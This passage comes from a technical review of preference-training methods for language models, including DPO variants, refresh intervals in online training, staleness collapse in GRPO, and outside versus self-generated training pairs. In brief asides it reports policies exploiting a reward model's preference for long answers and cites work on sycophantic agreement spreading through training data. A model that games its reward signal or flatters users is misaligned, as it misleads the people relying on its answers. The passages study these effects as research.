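Suppose the reward model estimates a 73% probability that the winning response is better. DPO treats it as certainly better and keeps widening the margin between the two implicit rewards. With α at 0, training moves the margin toward 1 and reduces it if it grows larger. This could limit the damage from lowering the losing response's probability too far, even if the reward model's judgments were no better. But two DPO variants that soften every label by the same amount did worse than DPO, so the estimates for individual pairs must matter. Using an implicit reward as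 the teacher also worked less well.

The main experiment trained a 2.8B Pythia model on 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A 7B gold model relabelled the pairs and evaluated the results. Iterative DPO used a third of the prompts in each of three rounds. For every prompt, the policy generated eight responses and the learned reward model picked the best and worst.

| Method | Win rate against starting policy | Win rate against preferred responses in the data | Average | Training hours |
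|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. DP3O took 42% less time, but it closed only about half the gap in average win rate and 40% of the gap in win rate against the preferred responses.

The comparison is also less closely matched than they suggest. They say the learning rate and batch size were the same throughout, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times as high for the reward model as for DPO, and a batch twice as large. DPO ran for only one epoch, about 73 updates, so longer training might have improved it.

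How the loss uses the reward model's judgments also matters. Distilled DPO, an earlier method, uses a squared error to train the implicit reward to match differences in the reward model's scores. It averaged 64.6%, only 1.3 points above DPO. DP3O's gains over DPO were smaller on larger models, where the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. These DPO scores come from an earlier paper, so small differences in training could account for part of the gains.

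### What happens when many labels are wrong

Iterative training depends heavily on the reward model being right. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preference labels before training and measured the same average win rates:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

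With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO made the model much worse, and its responses beat the starting policy's only 17% of the time. Offline DPO's responses did so 52% of the time, little better than no training.

Flipping 45% of labellers' choices leaves very little to learn from, because a response they would choose 73% of the time is then preferred only 52% of the time. A distilled label of 52% hardly changes the policy. Iterative DPO instead takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses and treats the preference between them as certain, however small the difference in score. The next round then starts from the damaged policy. Purely random mistakes would probably have left the policy closer to where it began, so the reward model had probably learned a consistent bias that training amplified.

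When Zhang and colleagues replaced all the labels with random ones, DPO memorized nearly all of them within three epochs, while the reward model's loss stayed near the level of random guessing. The collapse therefore doesn't show that reward models are worse at learning from noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO's output layer, which has about 103 million parameters in a 1.4B Pythia model, against roughly 2,000 for the reward model. But both have the same large network beneath that layer, so the result may reflect how easily each model learns random labels more than whether it can represent them. Either way, a reward model can resist noise during its own training and still do harm if iterative DPO turns its weak preferences into firm labels.

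### How much does each factor add?

Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with the policy's implicit reward choosing the winners and losers. Together with the main results, this covers all four combinations:

| | Policy's own implicit reward or original labels | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Original responses** | 63.3% (offline DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| **New responses each round** | 66.8% | 72.7% |

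New responses added 3.5 points without a separate reward model and 4.7 points with one. The reward model added 4.7 points on the original responses and 5.9 on the new ones. By this measure, the reward model accounts for 50% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO if it is added before the new responses, and 63% if it is added after them.

The split is approximate because DP3O uses the reward model's probabilities, while iterative DPO uses only which response the reward model prefers. When iterative DPO also used the probabilities, its win rate rose to 74.3%. Measured against that win rate, distillation accounts for about 43% of the total gain and new responses for the rest.

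Lin and colleagues found a larger role for the reward model in a similar experiment with Gemma 2B. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1%. Two rounds of training on new responses raised it to 11.1% when the implicit reward chose the pairs and to 13.9% when a separate reward model did. So about a quarter of the gain did not require the separate model. Even that quarter may not be due to sampling alone, since the later rounds also used new prompts.

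The replay experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests instead that the gain is due to the samples, since labels from a separate preference model usually weren't enough for offline training with the IPO loss to match online training.

For small models trained on chat data, the separate reward model probably provides about half of the gain, perhaps more. But the experiments that measured its share refreshed the responses only two or three times, so they may understate the gain from more frequent sampling.

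## How often must the responses be refreshed?

Fully online training refreshes the responses far more than two or three times. Lanchantin and colleagues compared schedules in between by varying s, the number of updates between refreshes. In their experiments, most of the advantage of online training remained at s = 10 and, on mathematics, even at s = 100.

### The training loop

The system keeps two copies of the model: a *generator*, which writes responses, and the policy, which learns from them. One step of semi-online DPO goes like this:

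1. The generator writes several responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. A reward model or an answer checker scores them.
3. The system picks one good and one bad response to each prompt. For general instructions it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For mathematics it takes a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, and skips the prompt if all the answers are right or all are wrong.
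4. The policy makes one DPO update on these pairs.
5. If s updates have passed since the last refresh, the generator copies the policy's weights.

At s = 10, the policy trains on responses from a generator whose weights are 0 to 9 updates old, or 4.5 on average.

In this loop, the reference policy can either stay at the starting model or take the policy's current weights whenever the generator does. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it in their semi-online and online DPO runs on mathematics and kept it fixed in their other runs.

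### Results on an 8B model

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The math runs used problems from the NuminaMath collection. The chat runs trained for up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the responses on the chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
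|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
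| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On Math500, every run that refreshed its responses beat offline DPO by at least 3.5 points. Those runs differ by at most 1.7 points, and each score has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the scores don't reliably rank them.

The gap between offline and online DPO is much larger on chat. With GPT-4-1106 as judge, refreshing the responses every ten updates (s = 10) achieved 95% of online DPO's AlpacaEval gain over offline DPO. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, however, s = 10 achieved only about 40% of the gain, while s = 5 matched online DPO. This drop did not appear with GPT-4-1106 as judge, so it may be specific to GPT-4o, but the evidence for s = 5 is somewhat stronger.

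The chat runs also isolate the effect of the refresh interval better than the mathematics runs do. All the chat DPO runs used the same fixed reference model, learning rate and beta, so only the refresh interval changed. On mathematics, the reference model stayed fixed in the offline DPO run but moved in the other DPO runs, which could account for part of the 5-point difference.

Some of the chat gain may still come from exploiting the reward model, which gives higher scores to long answers. Responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs, and the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-normalized reward to limit the effect. The gain also did not extend to math, where online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and math prompts together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, close to or above the results of training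 on each alone.

### When training breaks down

Three differences in setup may explain why s = 100 was fine for mathematics but unstable for chat. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts and used 32 per update, so they would go through all the prompts about three times in the 100 updates before a refresh. They also used a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which lets the policy move further from the reference, and a smaller epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer that damps updates when the gradient is tiny. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger epsilon made sudden divergence less common in DPO generally, so the s = 100 chat run might have been stable with other settings.

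Refreshing at every step doesn't guarantee stability either. On mathematics, online DPO with a fixed reference was prone to collapse into very short responses, and its reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so training on the preference pairs made the policy favor brevity far too strongly. When the reference was updated along with the generator, training stayed stable and responses slowly grew longer.

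Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply in all the online and semi-online mathematics runs, and fell less on chat. Offline DPO may also reduce entropy, but the measurements might not show this because the researchers took them on the training responses, which in the offline run come from the starting model. Adding an entropy reward to the objective did not reliably prevent the fall.

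### What one extra round can do

The idea of occasionally refreshing responses is almost as old as DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues credit early versions of iterative DPO to Xu, Lee and colleagues and to Xiong and colleagues, both in 2023, and say that it often improved on offline DPO. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues extended the idea with "self-rewarding" models, which judge their own responses between rounds of training.

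To learn how many rounds are worthwhile, one has to hold the total number of labels fixed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, did this with Gemma 2B, dividing the same number of comparisons among different numbers of rounds. Their method, BPO, also moves the reference at every refresh, to the model that wrote the new responses. The table gives win rates against human-written or dataset responses, averaged over three seeds:

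| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO, two rounds | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| DPO with new responses at every step, fixed reference | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO with new responses at every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

A single extra round produced 47% of BPO's full gain on summarization and 61% on helpfulness. This is useful when the labellers are human, because people can't judge new responses after every gradient step.

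Fresh responses produced only part of the gain. On summarization, generating new responses at every step added 5.2 points with a fixed reference model, and updating the reference model added another 12.3. On helpfulness, the same changes added 8.4 and 2.9 points. The same small reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so these figures measure how well each method optimized for that model's scores, which may differ from how good the responses are.

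### What a moving reference does

The formula for the optimal policy explains why the reference matters so much. If each round trains to its optimum and the reference then moves to the new policy, every round multiplies the probabilities by the same reward factor again. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with beta divided by k. In the three-response example, the probability of response a rises from 0.45 to 0.69 in the first round, then to 0.86 and 0.94. With a fixed reference it would stay at 0.69. A moving reference thus loosens the KL penalty without any change in beta. Xu, Li and colleagues kept beta at 0.1 for every method, so a lower beta might have let DPO with a fixed reference catch up a little. They ruled out the possibility that BPO does better only because its reference model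 is better, since on-policy DPO still did worse than BPO when its fixed reference was a fully trained BPO policy.

If the reference is reset to the current policy before every update, the two are identical when the update is computed. Every pair then has weight one half, and no penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point. BPO was unstable in this setting. Training with one set of LoRA weights (small matrices added to a frozen model) quickly deteriorated, so the researchers had to train five sets and merge them. In the mathematics runs on Llama, by contrast, moving the reference prevented a collapse. The two experiments differ in model, task and optimizer settings, and I don't think either supports a general rule.

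A moving reference may substitute for fresh responses. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fixed set of responses from other models, at each step setting the reference to the policy from just before the latest update. It also clipped the ratio of each token's policy probability to its reference probability, keeping it between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, offline training matched ordinary online training, whose AlpacaEval win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of ordinary offline training. This held whether the loss was DPO, GRPO or KTO (a relative of DPO that uses unpaired good and bad responses).

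Moving the reference accounted for most of the improvement, though clipping was needed to close the gap. The offline data also had to be fairly likely under the starting model; training on the least likely quarter gave clearly worse results. Liu and colleagues derive both changes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities. Their experiments don't distinguish that explanation from the simpler one that a moving reference lets the policy move further from the starting model.

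Their online baseline refreshed the responses every 32 updates, and they report that refreshing at every step was slower and gave worse results.

### Why a short delay does little harm

One update changes a policy only slightly, so responses from a few updates ago are close to what the policy would generate now. This is probably why light shuffling did no harm in the replay experiment by Tang and colleagues. The need for new responses depends on how far the policy has moved since the last refresh, and therefore on the size of the updates as well as their number.

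Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, make this precise. Under certain smoothness assumptions, they prove that the error that staleness adds to an update is at most proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the refresh. The error returns to zero at each refresh. They then trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without any special correction for old data. Both sizes gave the same results:

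| Learning rate | s = 8 | s = 16 | s = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at 32 updates | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of the refresh interval s and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and they collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate. The policy then moves about half as far per update, so it needs about as many refreshes as before to cover the same distance, and the longer interval mainly saves waiting time.

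For runs on the wrong side of the boundary, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. At a low rate, the reward may rise for hundreds of updates before it crashes, which can hide the problem. These times are approximate because the researchers recorded collapse only at refreshes and ran most settings only once.

The boundary varies between setups. The DPO run on mathematics at s = 100 succeeded with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the product of the two was about 30 times the level at which GRPO collapsed here. The comparison is rough because the DPO run's large Adam epsilon made its updates smaller, but the choice of loss probably also affects the boundary.

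### Which losses and models tolerate old responses?

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared losses in a set-up close to the central puzzle, with a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons and a gold model to measure quality. Each run trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy on summarization for 256 updates, generating new responses every 1 to 64 updates. PPO was the best method when fully online, and refreshing every two updates hardly hurt it, but its win rate fell steadily at longer intervals. Online DPO's win rate fell much less. It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at 64 updates per refresh, when the whole run used only four sets of responses.

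For PPO, runs at every refresh interval followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence. Old data slowed progress along that curve without making the trade-off worse, so longer training might recover some of the loss.

Imitating the better of two responses worked poorly when the responses were refreshed infrequently, even though in the replay experiment imitation coped well with shuffled data and the contrastive loss did not. The two tests make the data stale in different ways. Shuffling gives the policy some of the online run's best responses from the start, which is ideal for imitation. A long interval between refreshes gives it only responses from a weaker version of itself. Imitating those holds the policy back, but it can still learn from a contrastive loss which direction to move in.

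Larger policies lost less performance when the responses were refreshed less often. At 2.8 billion parameters, even 64 updates per refresh gave a result close to the best. Enlarging the reward model didn't have this effect.

The researchers then ran generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, so the policy always learned from responses one update old. For a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot, this was about 40% faster than ordinary online training and matched its quality in GPT-4 evaluations.

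### How old can the wrong answers be?

Standard GRPO stops learning from many tokens once the ratio of their current probability to their original one leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2. With 1,024 updates per refresh, this rule discards more and more of the data, and accuracy levels off early. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) widened the range to 0 to 5 in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then learned quickly from the old responses, but later collapsed.

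They traced the collapse to wrong answers that the policy had already learned to avoid. Suppose the tenth token of a wrong answer has become one ten-thousandth as likely as it was when the generator wrote it, while the other tokens are as likely as before. The current policy would almost never reach the eleventh token by that route. But GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, so it keeps pushing down the eleventh and later tokens at full strength. Leaving those later tokens out of the update prevented the collapse, while leaving out just the tenth token did not.

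The remedy drops a wrong answer from the update once any of its tokens becomes that unlikely. It generated new responses only four times in 4,096 updates, yet matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. Standard GRPO generated new ones every four updates and took about 50% longer on average.

This is close to the test proposed earlier for offline DPO, in which training would stop lowering the probability of a losing response once the policy had become unlikely to write it. The result supports the idea that outdated negative gradients cause much of the damage. It isn't decisive for preference training, because an answer checker supplied the labels and the policy still got some new responses.

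Another approach weights each old response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In principle this corrects the average update, but the weights can become very uneven. If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 64 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch is worth only about four equally weighted responses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a fall in this *effective sample size* reliably predicts noisier updates. The method kept training stable with responses 128 updates old by lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size fell and choosing a baseline that reduces the noise.

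### Large runs and long tasks

Developers of large systems accept some lag because it keeps the hardware busy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a maximum lag of eight updates worked best in its setup, where generators receive new weights even mid-response. *ECHO-2* (2026) found that GRPO stayed within about 5% of the synchronous result with a lag of up to six updates, but that a lag of eleven could make it unstable.

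The lag is harder to control in agent tasks, where a model may take many steps and use tools. As *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out, the policy keeps changing while a response is being written and while it waits to be used in training. An attempt that takes an hour will therefore be more out of date than one that takes a minute. Discarding every attempt above a fixed age would remove mostly long ones, including attempts at many of the harder tasks.

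The evidence on agents is still thin but follows the same pattern. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an AI agent reproduced a result by Hou and colleagues on reinforcement learning for agent tasks. At two model sizes, training without reweighting collapsed once the responses passed a certain age, while training that reweighted old responses remained stable.

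## When do other models' responses teach more than the model's own?

A model that trains only on its own responses can learn only from answers it already writes occasionally, even if the responses are fresh. Suppose one answer to a prompt is much better than the rest, and the model writes it with probability 0.001. If the model generates eight responses, the chance that they include the good answer is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The model would have to generate 693 responses for an even chance. A dataset of responses from better models may already contain the good answer.

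A general habit, such as checking a calculation, is easier to find because the model can learn it on one prompt and use it on others. With 61,000 prompts and two responses to each, a habit with probability 0.001 would appear in about 120 responses, but only about one pair in 500 would include it.

Training on other models' responses causes *distribution shift*, which here means that the policy trains on text it would rarely write. Lowering the probability of losing responses that are already unlikely can shift probability towards the policy's most likely outputs, and the pairs contain little information about the policy's own mistakes. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a weak model than for one that already writes good answers.

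### Outside responses first, own responses later

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO for two rounds each. In each round, a model trained either on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses come from many models, or on two of its own responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs, so only the source of the responses changed.

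The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
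| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama 3, which had already been through RLHF, always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, reached 33.3% when trained on outside responses first and then its own, but 22.2% in the reverse order.

On the other three models, outside responses did better in all nine comparisons, and a first round of training on their own responses made all three worse. Most of these differences are small. With 805 test prompts and a win rate near 5%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single comparison.

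Sun and colleagues explain the results with two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely writes what the labeller likes, so it learns more from varied outside responses. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it already writes fairly good responses and learns more by comparing them with each other.

They detect the boundary like this:

1. Take a prompt with two responses from the outside dataset, and have the model write two more.
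2. Have the preference model judge each of the model's responses against each outside one, which makes four comparisons.
3. Repeat this for about 2,000 prompts. If the outside responses win more often, train on them. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

The check takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of training. Before any preference training, Llama 3's own responses won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's won 40%, Qwen's 35%, Phi-2's 23% and Pythia's 22%. After a round of training on outside data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, which correctly predicted that it should switch to training on its own responses.

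With DPO, the rule picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but training on them added only 5.5 points, while outside data added 8.5. Sun and colleagues blame the quality of Zephyr's responses, which GPT-4 preferred to the outside ones only 46% of the time. But the check is meant to detect quality, so this failure mainly shows how much its result depends on the judge.

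The rule was also right in eight of nine cases with SLiC, though one of those was nearly a tie. In the ninth, following the rule meant training Llama 3 on its own responses after a round on outside ones, and its score fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. DPO had improved results in the same situation, so the loss function may be responsible.

The stage depends on the dataset as well as the model. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and a dataset of responses from much stronger models could put even Llama 3 back in the injection stage.

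### Variety, quality or contrast?

The check measures which responses are better, but Sun and colleagues argue that variety matters more than quality in the injection stage. To separate the two, they had Llama 3 write both responses in every pair and trained Zephyr on those:

| Source of the pairs | Gain from Zephyr's starting point | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 | +3.0 |
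| Llama 3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

GPT-4 preferred Llama 3's responses to UltraFeedback's winners 59% of the time, but in the first round they helped Zephyr less than half as much as UltraFeedback's responses did. In the second round they helped much more than UltraFeedback's, though still less than Zephyr's own responses.

This is good evidence that better responses don't always make better training data. It is weaker evidence that variety itself helps, because Sun and colleagues measure diversity by the difference in log-probability between the winner and the loser of a pair. An UltraFeedback pair usually contains responses from two different models, while a Llama 3 pair contains two samples from the same model. UltraFeedback may have helped more because its winners and losers were further apart.

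### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that this difference, or *delta*, can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what it already writes. To test this, they removed from UltraFeedback all the responses by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They also tried pairs in which Llama 3.1 8B's own response beat one from its 3B sibling. Scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

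| Model and pairs | Before | SFT on the winners | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Training the model to imitate the winning responses hurt performance every time, while training it to prefer them to the losing responses helped a little. Reversing the pairs in the last row lowered the score to 63.2, so the direction of the preference mattered.

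The gains were larger for Tülu 3's 8B SFT model. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 after training on preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on models of up to 72B parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, gave 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5. Geng and colleagues used no judge and assumed that the larger model's response was better. GPT-4o's choices matched this assumption 80.5% of the time, and training on those choices instead gave 62.9.

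A proof for logistic regression shows why this can work. Represent each model as a direction, and measure its quality by the cosine α of its angle with the ideal direction. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. It improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,N$$

where the subscripts stand for the teacher that supplies the chosen answers, the one that supplies the rejected answers, and the student. N measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. Suppose the cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so the teachers are right about 67% and 60% of the time and the student 80%. The left side is then 0.072, and the student improves if N is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly orthogonal, so N is usually small. But a better student has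 less room for error. At a cosine of 0.95, N must be below about 0.02.

Real teachers can easily share errors, especially if they come from the same family or learned from similar data. Geng and colleagues also didn't compare their pairs with responses sampled only from the student, so their results show that weak outside data can be useful but don't show that it beats on-policy data.

### How good must the winner be?

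Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved DPO when the rejected responses stayed the same, while changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. Better chosen responses also helped when the gap in quality between the two stayed constant.

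The paper's theory starts with coverage, meaning whether good responses appear in the data. It proves that a DPO update leaves a good response's probability unchanged if that response never appears in the data, though the proof ignores the side effects of shared weights.

For responses that do appear, Pan and colleagues derive the ideal DPO policy. If winners and losers are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, it is

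$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When beta is 1 and the reference policy generates the losers, the reference term cancels and the ideal policy is $\pi_w$, so DPO can't do better than the winners. Pan and colleagues similarly find that online DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning in a simplified setting where the winners stay fixed and the policy being trained keeps generating the losers.

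But under the same formula, delta learning can work when the losers come from a weaker model than the winners do. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 60% of the time, the model that writes the winners 40% and the model that writes the losers 20%. With beta at 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.4/0.2 = 1.2 for a correct answer and 0.4 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.3 for a wrong one. The trained policy is therefore correct 1.2/1.5 = 80% of the time, whereas imitating the winners would have pulled it down towards 40%.

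Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In their experiments, performance rose with the quality gap between winner and loser until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The winner's quality mattered mainly when it was well below the student's. Above the student's level, better winners added little to DPO but kept improving SFT.

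Strong preferred responses weren't enough to improve the student either. Pairing responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than before training and made both responses in a pair less likely. If both are far better than anything the student writes, making the rejected one less likely may remove behaviour that the student should learn. Tang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a weak policy on pairs of excellent responses.

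### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 changed

Tülu 3's developers combined outside responses with some of the model's own. They sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated response became the winner, and a random lower-rated one became the loser. In the pairs that *Tulu 3* calls on-policy, only one of the two responses came from the SFT model. These pairs made up about one in six of the base mix (19,444 of 116,355).

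Including them gave better average performance than using outside responses alone. Several other choices also mattered:

- More distinct prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same 64,000 prompts did not. With 383,000 such pairs, the average was about the same as with 64,000.
- Rewriting the responses in older datasets with newer models, and relabelling them, improved results.
- The judge made little difference. Five judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, gave averages between 56.6 and 57.3.
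- The final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 at 70B. The developers suspect that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than their 70B model.

The later Olmo 3 family includes thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Too few open models could generate such reasoning for a varied pool, so the developers used delta learning instead, with winners from Qwen3 32B and losers from Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the winners lowered a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so even responses from a much stronger model can be poor targets for imitation. The developers suspect that the 7B model had already learned from better examples.

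Olmo 3 then trained on the model's own responses, using online reinforcement learning with rewards from answer checkers and model judges. This raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9 when training started from the SFT model, and from 72.7 to 74.1 when it started from the DPO model. Outside pairs followed by the model's own responses worked best, as they did for Zephyr, although each figure comes from one run. For Olmo 3's ordinary chat models, the developers added pairs that a model judge had ranked, and the two kinds of data together improved results.

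### When the student learns style instead of quality

Under Pan and colleagues' formula, training makes a trait more common if winning responses have it more often than losing ones, whether or not the trait is useful. Geng and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case with a 3B model that usually wrote about six bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the winner had three headings and the loser had two, the model wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading.

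Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this is a general problem when one model writes all the winners and another all the losers. If a trait appears in a share $p_w$ of the winners and $p_l$ of the losers, it identifies the winner with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_w-p_l|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, choosing the label by bullet points alone is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models won't change this.

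Training OLMo 2 1B on the original preference data, built with many models and a judge, raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Training it on versions with responses rewritten by single pairs of models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. During training on these single-pair versions, models distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones much more accurately than on the original data, but their benchmark scores improved less or not at all. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge gave better results than single pairs for three of four student models, by up to 2 points, but still much worse results than the original data.

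This conflicts with the result from Geng and colleagues, who matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B with a single pair. The studies use different students and generating models, and no experiment isolates which difference matters. Traits other than style might also carry over. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which includes tests on delta-learning data, reports that excessive agreement with users can spread through neutral pairs.

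### How to mix the two sources

For a weak model, these results support starting with outside pairs from several generators, with a clear quality difference within each pair. Developers can then repeat the 2,000-prompt check after each round and switch to the model's own responses once the labeller prefers them. The check takes little compute, and it's worth running with a second judge because PairRM and GPT-4 gave conflicting results for Zephyr.

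The change can be gradual. Sun and colleagues suggest blending the sources more smoothly but leave that for future work. Tülu 3's half-and-half pairs are one way to blend them. The outside response can introduce new behaviour, while the model's own response provides feedback on its current behaviour. But if the outside response always wins, the model may learn to tell responses apart by source instead of quality, so a mixed dataset should also include pairs that the model's own response wins.

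## Where have simpler methods matched online reinforcement learning?

Developers can often get most of the benefit of a model's own responses without PPO or GRPO. Many simpler methods still sample responses from the current policy, then fine-tune it on the best ones. These methods are online by the definitions used here, so their success is evidence against the need for complicated losses, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that online training is unnecessary. Only a method that does well on a fixed set of responses suggests that developers could stop sampling during training.

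### Learning from the best of several samples

The simplest method is online filtered fine-tuning, also called reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the current policy generates new responses and is then fine-tuned on those that pass a filter.

*RAFT* (2023) notes that its method needs less memory because generation and training are separate, and that developers can read the filtered responses to check whether any exploit flaws in the reward model.

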